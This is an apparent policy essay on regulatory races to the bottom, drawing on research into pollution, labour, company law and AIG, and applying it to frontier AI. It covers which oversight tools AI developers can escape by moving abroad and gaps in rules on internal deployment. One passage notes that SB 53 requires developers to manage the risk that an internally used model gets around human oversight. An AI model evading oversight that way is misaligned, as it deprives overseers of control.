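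In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead tenfold, while Mexico left its own unchanged. NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021) summarises research by the economists Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen on what followed. US exports of used lead batteries to Mexico rose fourfold by the end of 2014. Value added in Mexican battery-recycling plants grew by 243 per cent between 2008 and 2013, after growing by 62 per cent in the previous five years. Low birthweight became more common within two miles of the plants than slightly further away. Companies exploited the difference between the two countries' limits and people were harmed, even though the governments were not competing and Mexico had not loosened its rules to attract the business.

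### Telling competition from coincidence

To show a race, researchers also need evidence that governments respond to one another, which is harder to observe. Suppose Ohio and Indiana both cut factory inspections in the same year. Each may be trying to keep factories from moving to the other. But a recession may have shrunk both budgets, a new president may have stopped pressing states to enforce the rules, or the same book about deregulation may have influenced officials in both states. In *The Race to the Middle*, the law professor William Magnuson argues that American state laws converge partly because states imitate each other, companies want rules they already know, and mainstream rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention.

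Researchers try to separate these explanations with a spatial-lag regression, an equation that predicts each government's policy partly from the policies of its rivals:

E_it = δ Σ_j w_ij E_jt + βX_it + s_i + y_t + ε_it

E_it is the policy of state i in year t, for example its inspections per factory. The sum is the "spatial lag", an average of the other states' policies in which the researcher weights each state j by how closely it competes with state i (w_ij). X_it is the state's own circumstances, such as unemployment and the governor's party. s_i accounts for permanent differences between states, y_t accounts for anything that affects every state in the same year, and ε_it is whatever remains unexplained. The researcher wants to know δ. If δ is 0.4, a state makes 0.4 fewer inspections per factory when its rivals' average falls by one.

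An ordinary regression would get δ wrong because Indiana and Ohio influence each other. Researchers usually address this by predicting rivals' policies from the rivals' own characteristics, such as income and population, and using those predictions in place of the actual policies. This method assumes that income in Indiana affects inspections in Ohio only through inspections in Indiana. That assumption could be false, because a boom in Indiana may also raise Ohio's tax revenue and pay for more inspectors there, without any competition between the states.

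A positive δ, even if estimated correctly, means only that states move in the same direction, which could be toward stricter regulation. A race to the bottom also requires that states follow rivals that loosen regulation and ignore rivals that tighten it.

### Enforcement in the American states

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. Enforcement is a suitable test because federal law sets the standards but leaves states wide discretion over inspections and penalties. Almost half of the senior staff Konisky surveyed at state environmental agencies believed that enforcement is an important factor in companies' decisions about where to build.

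Konisky found clear evidence that states respond to the states they compete with for investment. They followed their rivals both when doing so should have made them more attractive to industry and when it should have made them less attractive. Konisky thought the results supported a race to the top as much as a race to the bottom.

An average over all states could hide a race among the most exposed ones. A companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007), therefore estimated δ separately for the states that should feel the most pressure and for the rest. States with small economies seemed somewhat more responsive to their rivals. States with slow growth, heavy pollution or easily moved industries did not, and in several cases only the states that should have felt the least pressure responded at all. The finding on movable industries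 counts against the theory, which implies that states should respond most when their factories can leave. But Konisky's measure of mobility was rough, since it counted an industry as movable if its plants had low fixed costs and ignored factors like the need to be near suppliers.

Other researchers disagree about whether states respond to stricter or laxer rivals. Among the studies that Konisky reviews, Fredriksson and Millimet found that states reacted to rivals that started out stricter but not to those that started out laxer. Neal Woods found the reverse in mine safety, where states adjusted their enforcement if it was stricter than their rivals' but not if it was laxer. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (2021), Woods studied laws that forbid a state's agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Many states have such laws, and Woods found that economic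 competition between states drove their spread. Such a law probably does more lasting damage than a drop in inspections, because a new governor can restore the inspections but needs the legislature to repeal a statute.

### Labour rights on paper and in practice

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied the method to 135 countries over 17 years. They found that when other countries' labour standards fell, a country's standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

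An earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), estimates the size of the effect using a slightly larger sample. Its index covers 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the rights to form a union and to strike, but leaves out wages and working conditions. If every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) lowered a country's score by 3.8 per cent, or by 5.1 per cent among countries with weak standards. In the main version, which gives large economies more weight, the effect was significant for labour practices but not for labour laws. Countries that had ratified the main international labour conventions had better laws but worse practices than others. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments pass the laws to look good and then ignore violations.

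These results depend on how the study controls for changes over time. Labour rights were declining in most of the sample, and Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for this with a smooth trend instead of a separate term for each year (y_t in the equation). When they used yearly terms, δ was −5.8, which would mean that countries raised their standards steeply whenever others cut theirs. They reasonably treat that figure as an artefact. Each country's own standards are excluded from the average of its rivals, so a country with high standards faces a slightly lower average than one with low standards, and this alone produces a negative link.

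But the smooth trend is a poor substitute, because it cannot account for shared shocks such as a debt crisis or a sudden change in world opinion, which the method is supposed to remove. The weights make this worse, since they give nearly every country the same list of rivals in the same proportions. It is therefore hard to tell from such data whether a country is following its competitors or changing along with the rest of the world.

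Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tried to define rivals better by giving most weight to countries that export similar goods in large amounts. They looked only at cases in which a country's rivals had, on balance, let labour rights deteriorate. In 137 countries between 1985 and 2002, the estimated response was effectively zero (0.004, with a standard error of 0.025). A second dataset, covering 144 countries up to 2010, also gave no evidence of a race to the bottom.

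Research on competition for export markets leaves open whether countries cut labour rights to attract investors. Im and McLaren (2021) doubt that theory predicts they would. Stronger labour rights can transfer income from a foreign company to local workers, which gives a government a reason to strengthen them as foreign companies arrive. Im and McLaren's early tests found no strong effect.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for "regulatory chill", in which governments leave standards unchanged for fear of losing business. This may be the more relevant danger for AI, where many rules do not exist yet. The researchers tested for it indirectly, by checking whether countries improved their standards after their rivals did, as they should if competition had been holding them back. They found no sign that countries did so.

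### Delaware and the market for company law

Competition among governments should have its strongest effect in company law, because a company can change its legal home with only paperwork. Cary and Winter disagreed about whether Delaware's success in attracting incorporations harmed shareholders.

*Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2020) examines where firms chose to incorporate between 1995 and 2013. Most firms disliked laws that protect managers, such as statutes that hinder takeovers or shield officers from liability. The paper estimates that Delaware would lose significant market share and revenue if it adopted such laws, even though firms are slow to move. This supports Winter's view that investors' distrust of lax states discourages states from competing through lax laws.

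Nevada has gained ground as a rival to Delaware because some small firms want a different kind of company law from most firms. Competition has therefore sorted firms between states rather than pushing every state to the same low standard.

Brandeis's account is also less convincing than it once was. Lamoreaux now thinks the race that New Jersey started in 1889 has been greatly overstated. A few northeastern states had abandoned antitrust enforcement by the early twentieth century, but other states increased theirs, particularly on the plains, where farmers and other opponents of big business had more influence. Shareholder protection is separate from antitrust, so Delaware could serve investors well while doing nothing about monopoly.

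### AIG's choice of supervisor

Financial companies have sometimes been able to choose a supervisor as well as a legal home. In September 2008, the federal government rescued the insurance group AIG from near collapse. AIG's troubles centred on a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, that had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower fails to pay. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the official US inquiry into the crisis concluded that AIG had placed much of this business in London and selected a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

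That office supervised savings banks and the companies that owned them. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, with assets of $1.1 billion in 2010, the office supervised the whole group, including a subsidiary that it described in 2007 as a $119 billion business. The inquiry found that the office could not supervise an institution of AIG's size and complexity, and did not understand that its responsibility extended to Financial Products.

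The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Targeted Review* (2007) reports that its inspectors examined risk management on site at AIG Financial Products between April and July 2007, more than a year before the rescue. Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* reports that the office's acting director, Scott Polakoff, later told a Senate committee that, despite this access, the office had not fully assessed the dangers in AIG's complex instruments.

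In its defence, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) pointed out that Financial Products was operating long before the office became AIG's supervisor in 2000. Lax supervision by the office therefore cannot explain why AIG started the business, though it may explain why AIG let it grow. The inquiry's finding leaves open whether the office was weak because it wanted to attract companies like AIG or because it had too few people who understood derivatives. Congress abolished the office after the crisis, but *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the inspector general for the bank rescue programme (SIGTARP), noted that AIG's non-insurance financial business had by then gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator.

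### How far the older evidence applies to AI

There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so losing one would hurt a government far more than losing a factory hurt a typical American state. Konisky cites the political scientist Kathryn Harrison's argument that a government's response to a company's threat to leave depends on whether the threat is credible, how much the departure would hurt, and how politically damaging it would be to give in. Because the departure of a frontier developer would hurt more, governments might concede more to these companies than American states did to factories.

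The small number of developers also means that nobody can run a useful spatial-lag regression on frontier AI. The evidence has to come from individual cases where, as with AIG, it is fairly clear what happened but much less clear why. Averages would be of limited use anyway if one company causes the damage. Even if a study of all financial firms had found that supervisors were generally effective, AIG would still have needed a rescue.

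Pollution and violations of labour rights are also easier to detect than unsafe AI models, because monitors measure dirty air and unions report violations. If domestic politics usually keeps standards from falling, as Carruthers and Lamoreaux argue, someone at home has to notice when they slip. People living near a noisy data centre easily notice it. A developer's internal deployment of an unsafe model looks more like AIG's swaps, whose danger became obvious to outsiders only when the company was failing.

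Pollution control is usually a modest part of a manufacturer's expenses, which helps to explain why so many factories stayed where they were. Production did move when a rule changed drastically, as with lead. Publishing a safety report presumably costs little compared with a developer's spending on chips and salaries, so a duty to publish one may also have only a mild effect on where developers locate. The same reasoning does not extend to a rule that delays a new model.

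Finally, the American states in Konisky's studies were competing above a federal minimum. Their programmes had to be at least as strict as the national standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the law itself in states without an approved programme. Before 1970 the states mostly regulated air pollution themselves, and Greenstone notes that few found it in their interest to impose strict rules on local polluters, though that may have had little to do with competition. State AI laws have no comparable federal minimum, so the absence of a clear race to the bottom in pollution enforcement is less reassuring about AI than it first appears.

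## Which AI rules a company can avoid by moving

There is no federal minimum behind state AI laws, so a developer could avoid California's law by moving to Texas if that law is a location-based rule, which applies only to developers in the state. A market-access rule would still bind the developer if it kept its customers in California.

A rule may legally bind a foreign developer but be hard to enforce if the developer has no local staff to question, office to search or bank account to seize. The government can still threaten to close its market to the developer. That threat is strong if the market is large and the breach is serious, but it is hardly believable over a late report.

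### The scope of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act defines which companies must obey the Act. A provider, roughly a company that develops an AI system or model, must comply if it makes that system or model available on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in San Francisco that sells to Europeans therefore has the same duties as one in Paris. The Act also covers foreign companies if someone in the EU uses the output of their AI system. It might, for example, cover a firm in India that uses AI to rank job applicants and sends the ranking to an employer in Madrid.

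The Act also covers organisations located in the Union that use AI systems in their work. None of the grounds for coverage depends on where the computers are.

Suppose a Paris developer moves to London. It still has to follow the EU AI Act for every model it sells in the EU. It escapes some duties that came from using AI systems at its Paris office, and French officials can no longer visit the laboratory. It would have to give up a market of about 450 million people to escape the rest.

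The move could make the Act harder to enforce, though. For AI systems classed as high-risk, the Act also gives duties to importers and distributors, who are often in Europe and easy to reach. The law firm Freshfields points out that these roles do not apply to general-purpose models. If a foreign developer of such a model ignores the Act, the EU has to pursue the developer itself or its authorised representative in Europe.

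### What ties a developer to California

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

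Neither definition mentions California or requires a developer to have an office, a computer or even a customer there. But a state cannot regulate a company that has no connection to it. In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts expects California to apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, addresses its advice in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) to companies that "do business in California". If the lawyers are right, SB 53 works mainly as a market-access rule, and a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to follow it.

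The US Constitution might limit how far a state's AI rules can reach beyond its borders. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although nearly all of the pigs lived in other states. The industry group American Innovators Network accepts in *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* that, after this case, a law's effects outside the state are not enough to invalidate it, but it finds the remaining limits unclear.

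a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that state rules on how companies develop models are vulnerable. It gives two reasons: the costs in other states substantially outweigh the benefits at home, and developers have few ways to reduce those costs. The second reason marks a real difference from the pork case. A farmer can keep a separate herd for California, but a developer can hardly train a separate frontier model for it. Still, SB 53 mostly requires documents. It should be easier to defend than a rule about how to train a model, because writing a report costs little.

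Contrary to a common claim, a developer generally could not escape such a law by moving its headquarters if it wanted to keep its customers in the state and the courts accepted the market-access reading. Moving would let it escape a law that applied only to companies based there.

### Which oversight tools survive a move

The table applies this reasoning to other tools, for a developer that moves its headquarters, laboratory and staff abroad but keeps selling in the market it left.

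| Tool | Does the move escape it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | No, for models it sells there | The government can make test results a condition of sale. It has no such hold over a model the developer keeps for itself. |
| Incident reporting | Mostly no | The duty can come with selling, but officials have few ways to discover an incident that a foreign laboratory hides. |
| Transparency reports | No | The developer has to publish them when it releases a model. |
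| Licensing | Depends on the licence | The developer still needs a licence to sell. It no longer needs a licence to train if the training has moved too. |
| Inspection of laboratories | Yes | Inspectors have no right of entry in another country. |
| Whistleblower protection | Mostly yes | Employment law usually depends on where people work. |
| Monitoring of computing use | Only if the computing moves too | The duty would normally fall on whoever runs the data centre. |
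| Emergency shutdown | Partly | The government can order the developer to stop serving local users, but it cannot cut the power to computers abroad. |
| Data-centre permits | Only by building elsewhere | The permit belongs to the site, wherever the headquarters is. |

Whistleblower protection is the only tool in SB 53 that leaving California would probably weaken. The law bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A researcher fired in Austin for such a report would have to persuade a court that California's labour code covers a job in Texas. Even a transfer to the company's New York office might affect an employee's protection. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act otherwise resembles SB 53 but has no whistleblower protection.

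According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), Californian proposals in 2024 included a "kill switch" and mandatory independent audits. A state could require both as conditions of sale, which would make them hard to avoid by moving, but SB 53 includes neither. It also gives officials no right to enter a laboratory.

### How strict rules spread

Strict rules in a large market can change what companies do elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Once manufacturers had redesigned their cars for California, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere, and other states adopted them. The effect depends on a large, rich market whose voters want strict rules, trade that gives outside producers a reason to comply, and producers who benefit when their rivals at home must meet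 the same standard. Smuha expected AI rules to spread the same way.

The law professor Anu Bradford's Brussels effect can occur without any other government changing its law. Companies apply an EU rule worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, and the product must be costly to split into different versions.

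AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells it in many countries, so a rule about training would probably affect every user. a16z regards this reach as a constitutional weakness in state laws, because a developer cannot confine the cost of compliance to one state. But a developer can easily limit other changes to one country, such as adding a filter, switching off a feature or delaying the model's release.

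Reports are even easier to keep separate. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Developers that sign it must give the European AI Office their safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce serious risks. They must publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risk (METR, 2026), so a government in Brazil may learn little from the EU rule. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks online, where officials in any country can read them.

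In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to both Californian and EU rules. All four are based in the United States, so the EU can bring foreign developers under its law.

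It is harder to tell whether they also follow the code outside Europe. Their public safety policies don't show that they do, because companies began publishing such policies almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The first appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve companies that have them include Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Lawmakers seem to have copied the companies, as the findings at the start of SB 53 describe such frameworks as existing industry best practice.

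SB 53 added a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, and the law sets no minimum standard for its content. The developer can also weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared all public versions of twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of each revision, and found that those accounts left out weakenings more often than strengthenings. A developer under competitive pressure could therefore lower its standards everywhere without moving.

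### What happens before any sale

Bradford's condition that the target of a regulation cannot easily move holds for consumers but not for laboratories. Much of the risk from frontier AI arises inside a laboratory, during training and internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often use versions of their models that comply with any request, and sometimes let them change code or start training runs. No customer or outside researcher is there to notice a problem. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The paper also cites a METR estimate that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

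A market-access rule can cover some of what a developer does before selling a model. Signatories of the EU code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and the EU can ask for the record of these assessments when the developer wants to sell the model there. If the developer never sells it there, the EU may never see the record.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU Act directly covers internal deployment. The Act covers selling and also "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) took "putting into service" to include internal deployment of models as well as systems. But Article 2 uses that phrase only for AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. General-purpose models come under the Act when a developer places them on the market.

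Pistillo therefore relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. An internal coding agent would probably count as such a system. The recital would cover most important internal models, because a model can do little until the developer connects it to other software.

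Developers also have a counterargument in the same recital, which exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its automated research fits this description, and the EU could answer that the research is essential to the developer's next product. The Act separately exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial model development should not qualify.

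Even if the EU won that argument, a developer might avoid the Act by choosing where to use the model. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would cover a developer's staff in European offices, and perhaps research results that an American laboratory sends to them. A developer that used a model only in California and shared none of its output with European staff could plausibly argue that the Act did not apply until the model went on sale. If a model stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect the EU to receive mainly the general safety framework, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the developer places it on the market.

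SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

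Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively" and that officials have no independent way to check the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and public disclosure of the internal risk assessments, but lawmakers dropped both to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they have and who is responsible. This would make the summaries more useful, but officials would still have to rely on the developer's own account.

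As written, these duties do not depend on a sale or a location, so they would still apply to a developer that moved abroad and kept selling in California. They may also be the hardest part of the law to defend in court. The state would have to argue that a company that sells one model to Californians must therefore report on a different model that it uses only in another country. New York would have a weaker argument, because the RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

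The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, has a similar gap. It would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know that the developer was covered. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only when the model left the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years undetected unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

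Thieves can also steal a model before anyone sells it. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. The EU code is stricter because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. Neither rule lets a foreign government guard the building where the weights are stored or arrest the thief.

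Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. California could try to create such a system for laboratories in San Francisco, but not for one in Abu Dhabi. Because it has no such system now, a developer that left today would escape few existing duties. California would mainly lose the ability to inspect the developer if it later decided to.

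### When the computers are in a third country

Suppose a British developer rents computers in Malaysia from an American cloud company. The Malaysian government can inspect the building and cut off the electricity, unless it has already given up some of that authority, for example by agreeing to a "data embassy" where foreign law governs the data. The government probably cannot tell what the computers are doing, especially if the data are encrypted.

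When a developer in Britain trains a model on an American cloud company's computers in Malaysia, Britain can question the developer's staff, demand documents and order the developer to stop, but it cannot send inspectors to Malaysia without permission. The United States can give orders to the cloud company, which knows who its customers are and how much computing they use. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

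Governments and companies have already fought over this kind of power. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand them over. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets prosecutors with a valid order obtain data that American providers control, wherever it is stored. If the country where the data is stored forbids the disclosure, the company risks breaking one law by obeying the other. An order to the cloud company may also achieve little if only the customer can decrypt the data.

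AI laws differ in how much they depend on where the computers are. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses for training, wherever it happens. A model that runs in a New York data centre arguably "operates" in the state, so the RAISE Act might cover a developer that has no staff or customers there. That developer could avoid the law by renting computers in New Jersey instead.

If the British developer moved its researchers to a country that did not oversee them, Malaysia could still cut power to the computers and the United States could still order the cloud company to end the contract, but neither could easily question the researchers. If the developer kept its researchers in Britain and rented computers in another country, only Malaysia would lose its ability to shut the model down. Moving the computing is much easier than moving the researchers, because the developer only needs to copy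 files and find spare machines. A shutdown order in one country might stop a model only briefly, unless the home governments of the developer and the cloud company supported it.

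## How far taxes and rules change where AI companies locate

A company can quickly copy a model to another country once a data centre there is ready. But companies choose where to build data centres years earlier, and governments spend heavily trying to influence that choice. Economists have studied such incentives for decades, but they know much less about how AI rules affect where companies locate, especially frontier developers.

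### What incentives buy

An incentive changes where a company locates only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The "but for" share is economists' term for the part of the subsidised activity that would not have happened but for the incentive. If the share is 12 per cent, the other 88 per cent would have come anyway.

*Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill 2026), a draft from a free-market think tank, summarises the main studies. Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates of the share of subsidised firms that would have decided differently without the incentive. The estimates ranged from roughly 2 to 25 per cent, with a central value of about 12. Slattery and Zidar (2020) found that individually negotiated deals averaged about $178 million for some 1,500 promised jobs, with little evidence that they raised broader economic growth.

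Slattery (2025) models the competition between states for firms as an auction. Each state bids up to what the firm is worth to it, and the firm chooses the state where its profit plus the subsidy is highest. Slattery estimates that the bidding transferred about $40 billion to firms and produced about $13 billion in gains, and that banning subsidies would lower welfare by less than 5 per cent.

When states bid against each other, incentives can be expensive even if they change few firms' locations. Suppose a firm would earn most in Ohio, and Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky each offer it $100 million. The firm goes to Ohio, as it would have with no offers at all. Yet if Ohio alone had withdrawn its offer, it might have lost the firm. The but-for share therefore depends on what other states offer, and an incentive that matters a lot to one state may matter very little to all of them together. Consistent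 with this, a 2008 study by Chirinko and Wilson, which Hill also cites, found that state investment incentives largely moved activity across state lines instead of creating it.

### How 90 per cent became 30

The most influential estimate of the but-for share for data centres came from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. JLARC calculated that, over 20 years, the state's sales tax exemption was worth 21 per cent of the operating costs of the data centres that used it. It then looked up that percentage on Bartik's scale, which relates the size of an incentive to the activity it is likely to cause. The scale gave a share of "up to 90 percent", and JLARC used 90 in its estimates of the exemption's benefits.

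Virginia's 90 per cent figure was not based on observing where companies located. JLARC warned that the scale considers only costs and omits all other factors in a company's choice. Even so, when Georgia evaluated its own exemption in 2022, it had little data and used Virginia's figure.

Three years later, Georgia had records of 34 data centres that used the exemption or had applied for it, along with a commercial database covering every state. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used both to fit a regression that allowed for permanent differences between places and for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They attributed 30 per cent of Georgia's data-centre activity to the exemption and concluded that the rest would have come without it.

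This is better evidence than the borrowed figure, but still rough. Justice and Shepherd had to estimate employment partly from floor area, and they give no uncertainty range for the 30 per cent figure. Their method also cannot fully separate the exemption's effect from other changes while it was in force, such as the growth of a trained construction workforce around Atlanta. Bartik's 12 per cent may be too low for data centres, because most of his estimates concern ordinary business incentives, and an exemption covering expensive computers is unusually large.

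The choice of share matters enormously when a government asks what it paid for each job. The basic calculation is

cost per induced job = tax break / (but-for share × jobs added)

Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) records a tax benefit of $1.94 billion and 1,610 added jobs in the 2025 fiscal year. If the exemption caused 30 per cent of those jobs, or 483, the tax benefit was about $4.0 million for each job it caused.

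Justice and Shepherd point out that the state loses revenue only on the data centres that would have come without the exemption, because it would never have collected sales tax from the others. The last column of the table counts only that loss, assuming that the same share applies to the tax break as to the jobs.

| But-for share | Jobs induced | Tax break per induced job | Revenue really lost per induced job |
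|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,449 | $1.3 million | $0.13 million |
| 30% | 483 | $4.0 million | $2.8 million |
| 12% | 193 | $10.0 million | $8.8 million |

A supporter and an opponent of the exemption can use the same official figures to calculate costs per job that differ more than sixtyfold. The example is also crude because one year's tax break covers replacement computers in older buildings, the jobs last longer than a year, and the job count leaves out construction, which produces most of the economic benefit. For comparison, Hill reports Bartik's estimate that a typical incentive costs about $200,000 per induced job.

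### Power, delay and tax

Companies appear to consider tax late in the search for a site. According to Justice and Shepherd, they first rule out places prone to floods, hurricanes or earthquakes, then look at roads, water and fibre, and above all at the cost and availability of electricity. They usually turn to incentives once they have a short list. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, reviews other research and similarly ranks power and grid capacity first, fibre close behind, and tax incentives lower, alongside land costs and permits. Neither ranking includes AI safety rules, which mostly bind developers, not building owners.

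JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) attributes Northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres to its fibre network, cheap and reliable energy, available land and nearby customers, as well as the state's sales tax exemption. Industry representatives, who have an obvious interest in keeping the exemption, unanimously told JLARC that letting it expire would make it harder to attract new data centres and keep existing ones. About 90 per cent of the industry uses the exemption, but a company that would have come anyway would use it too.

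In 2019 they gave JLARC a more informative answer, saying that the exemption was the deciding factor when two sites had similar costs. This is consistent with companies considering tax breaks late in their search for a site. A tax break may do little to attract a company to a region without spare power, but it may determine which of two counties with spare power the company chooses.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) tries to estimate the effect of these factors in dollars. Its model, built at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, covers 12 years of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre and includes an allowance for its value afterwards. In the United States, the data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion to its owner. The table shows how much value it would lose under various changes.

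| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening one year later | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months later | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months later | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Electricity price rises by a quarter | $110 million |

A typical package of state tax breaks is therefore worth about as much as opening a data centre six months sooner. If one state can connect a data centre to the grid a year before its neighbour can, the neighbour's tax breaks will probably not make up for the delay.

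Delay is expensive because the chips bring in revenue as soon as they start running, nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Cheap land and labour matter little because computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost and sells at similar prices around the world. A sales tax exemption is one of the few ways a state can lower what a company pays for that equipment.

The $338 million is only about 3 per cent of the value of the whole data centre project. The 21 per cent that JLARC calculated sounds much larger, but it is a share of operating costs. A scale based on JLARC's figure can make the same kind of tax break look decisive.

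Speed also explains much of the ranking of countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They rank the Emirates first of ten countries, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, but this does not account for the war between the United States and Iran. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth place, almost 8 per cent behind.

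The model calculates what would be profitable, not what companies did, and it relies on public data about a secretive industry. The paper presents the general pattern as more reliable than any single figure. The model also leaves out most differences in customers, which may matter more than costs. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a data centre's value. A strict rule could therefore attract a data centre if it also brought customers, as a requirement to store certain data within the country might.

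Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to locate where rates are lowest or move computing abroad, but they do not estimate how many would. The Carnegie figures suggest that a moderate tax would rarely be enough by itself to make a company relocate, since a 25 per cent rise in the price of electricity costs less than a three-month delay. Data on the effect of such a tax may soon be available, because Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears, according to Faivre and Cen, to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use.

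In two older disputes in Washington State, Yahoo and Microsoft stopped work on data-centre expansions after officials decided that they did not qualify for a tax deferral, according to ProPublica. In 2008 the governor proposed a partial sales tax rebate. Halting work is stronger evidence that taxes affect where companies build than a warning is, because the company loses something by stopping. But a company that expects the state to give in also has a reason to stop work temporarily, to press for a tax break.

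In 2009, North Carolina was the favourite for an Apple data centre until the company indicated that it preferred Virginia. Justice and Shepherd recount that North Carolina's legislature quickly passed an incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia responded by widening its own tax exemption the next year. These events do not show whether Apple was really interested in Virginia, but both legislatures changed their laws as though taxes would decide where companies located.

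AI may make data centres easier to move. Services such as financial transactions need computers close to the customer because distance causes delay, but training a large model does not. JLARC therefore expects that remote areas with the power and land could compete for this work. More places will probably be able to undercut one another.

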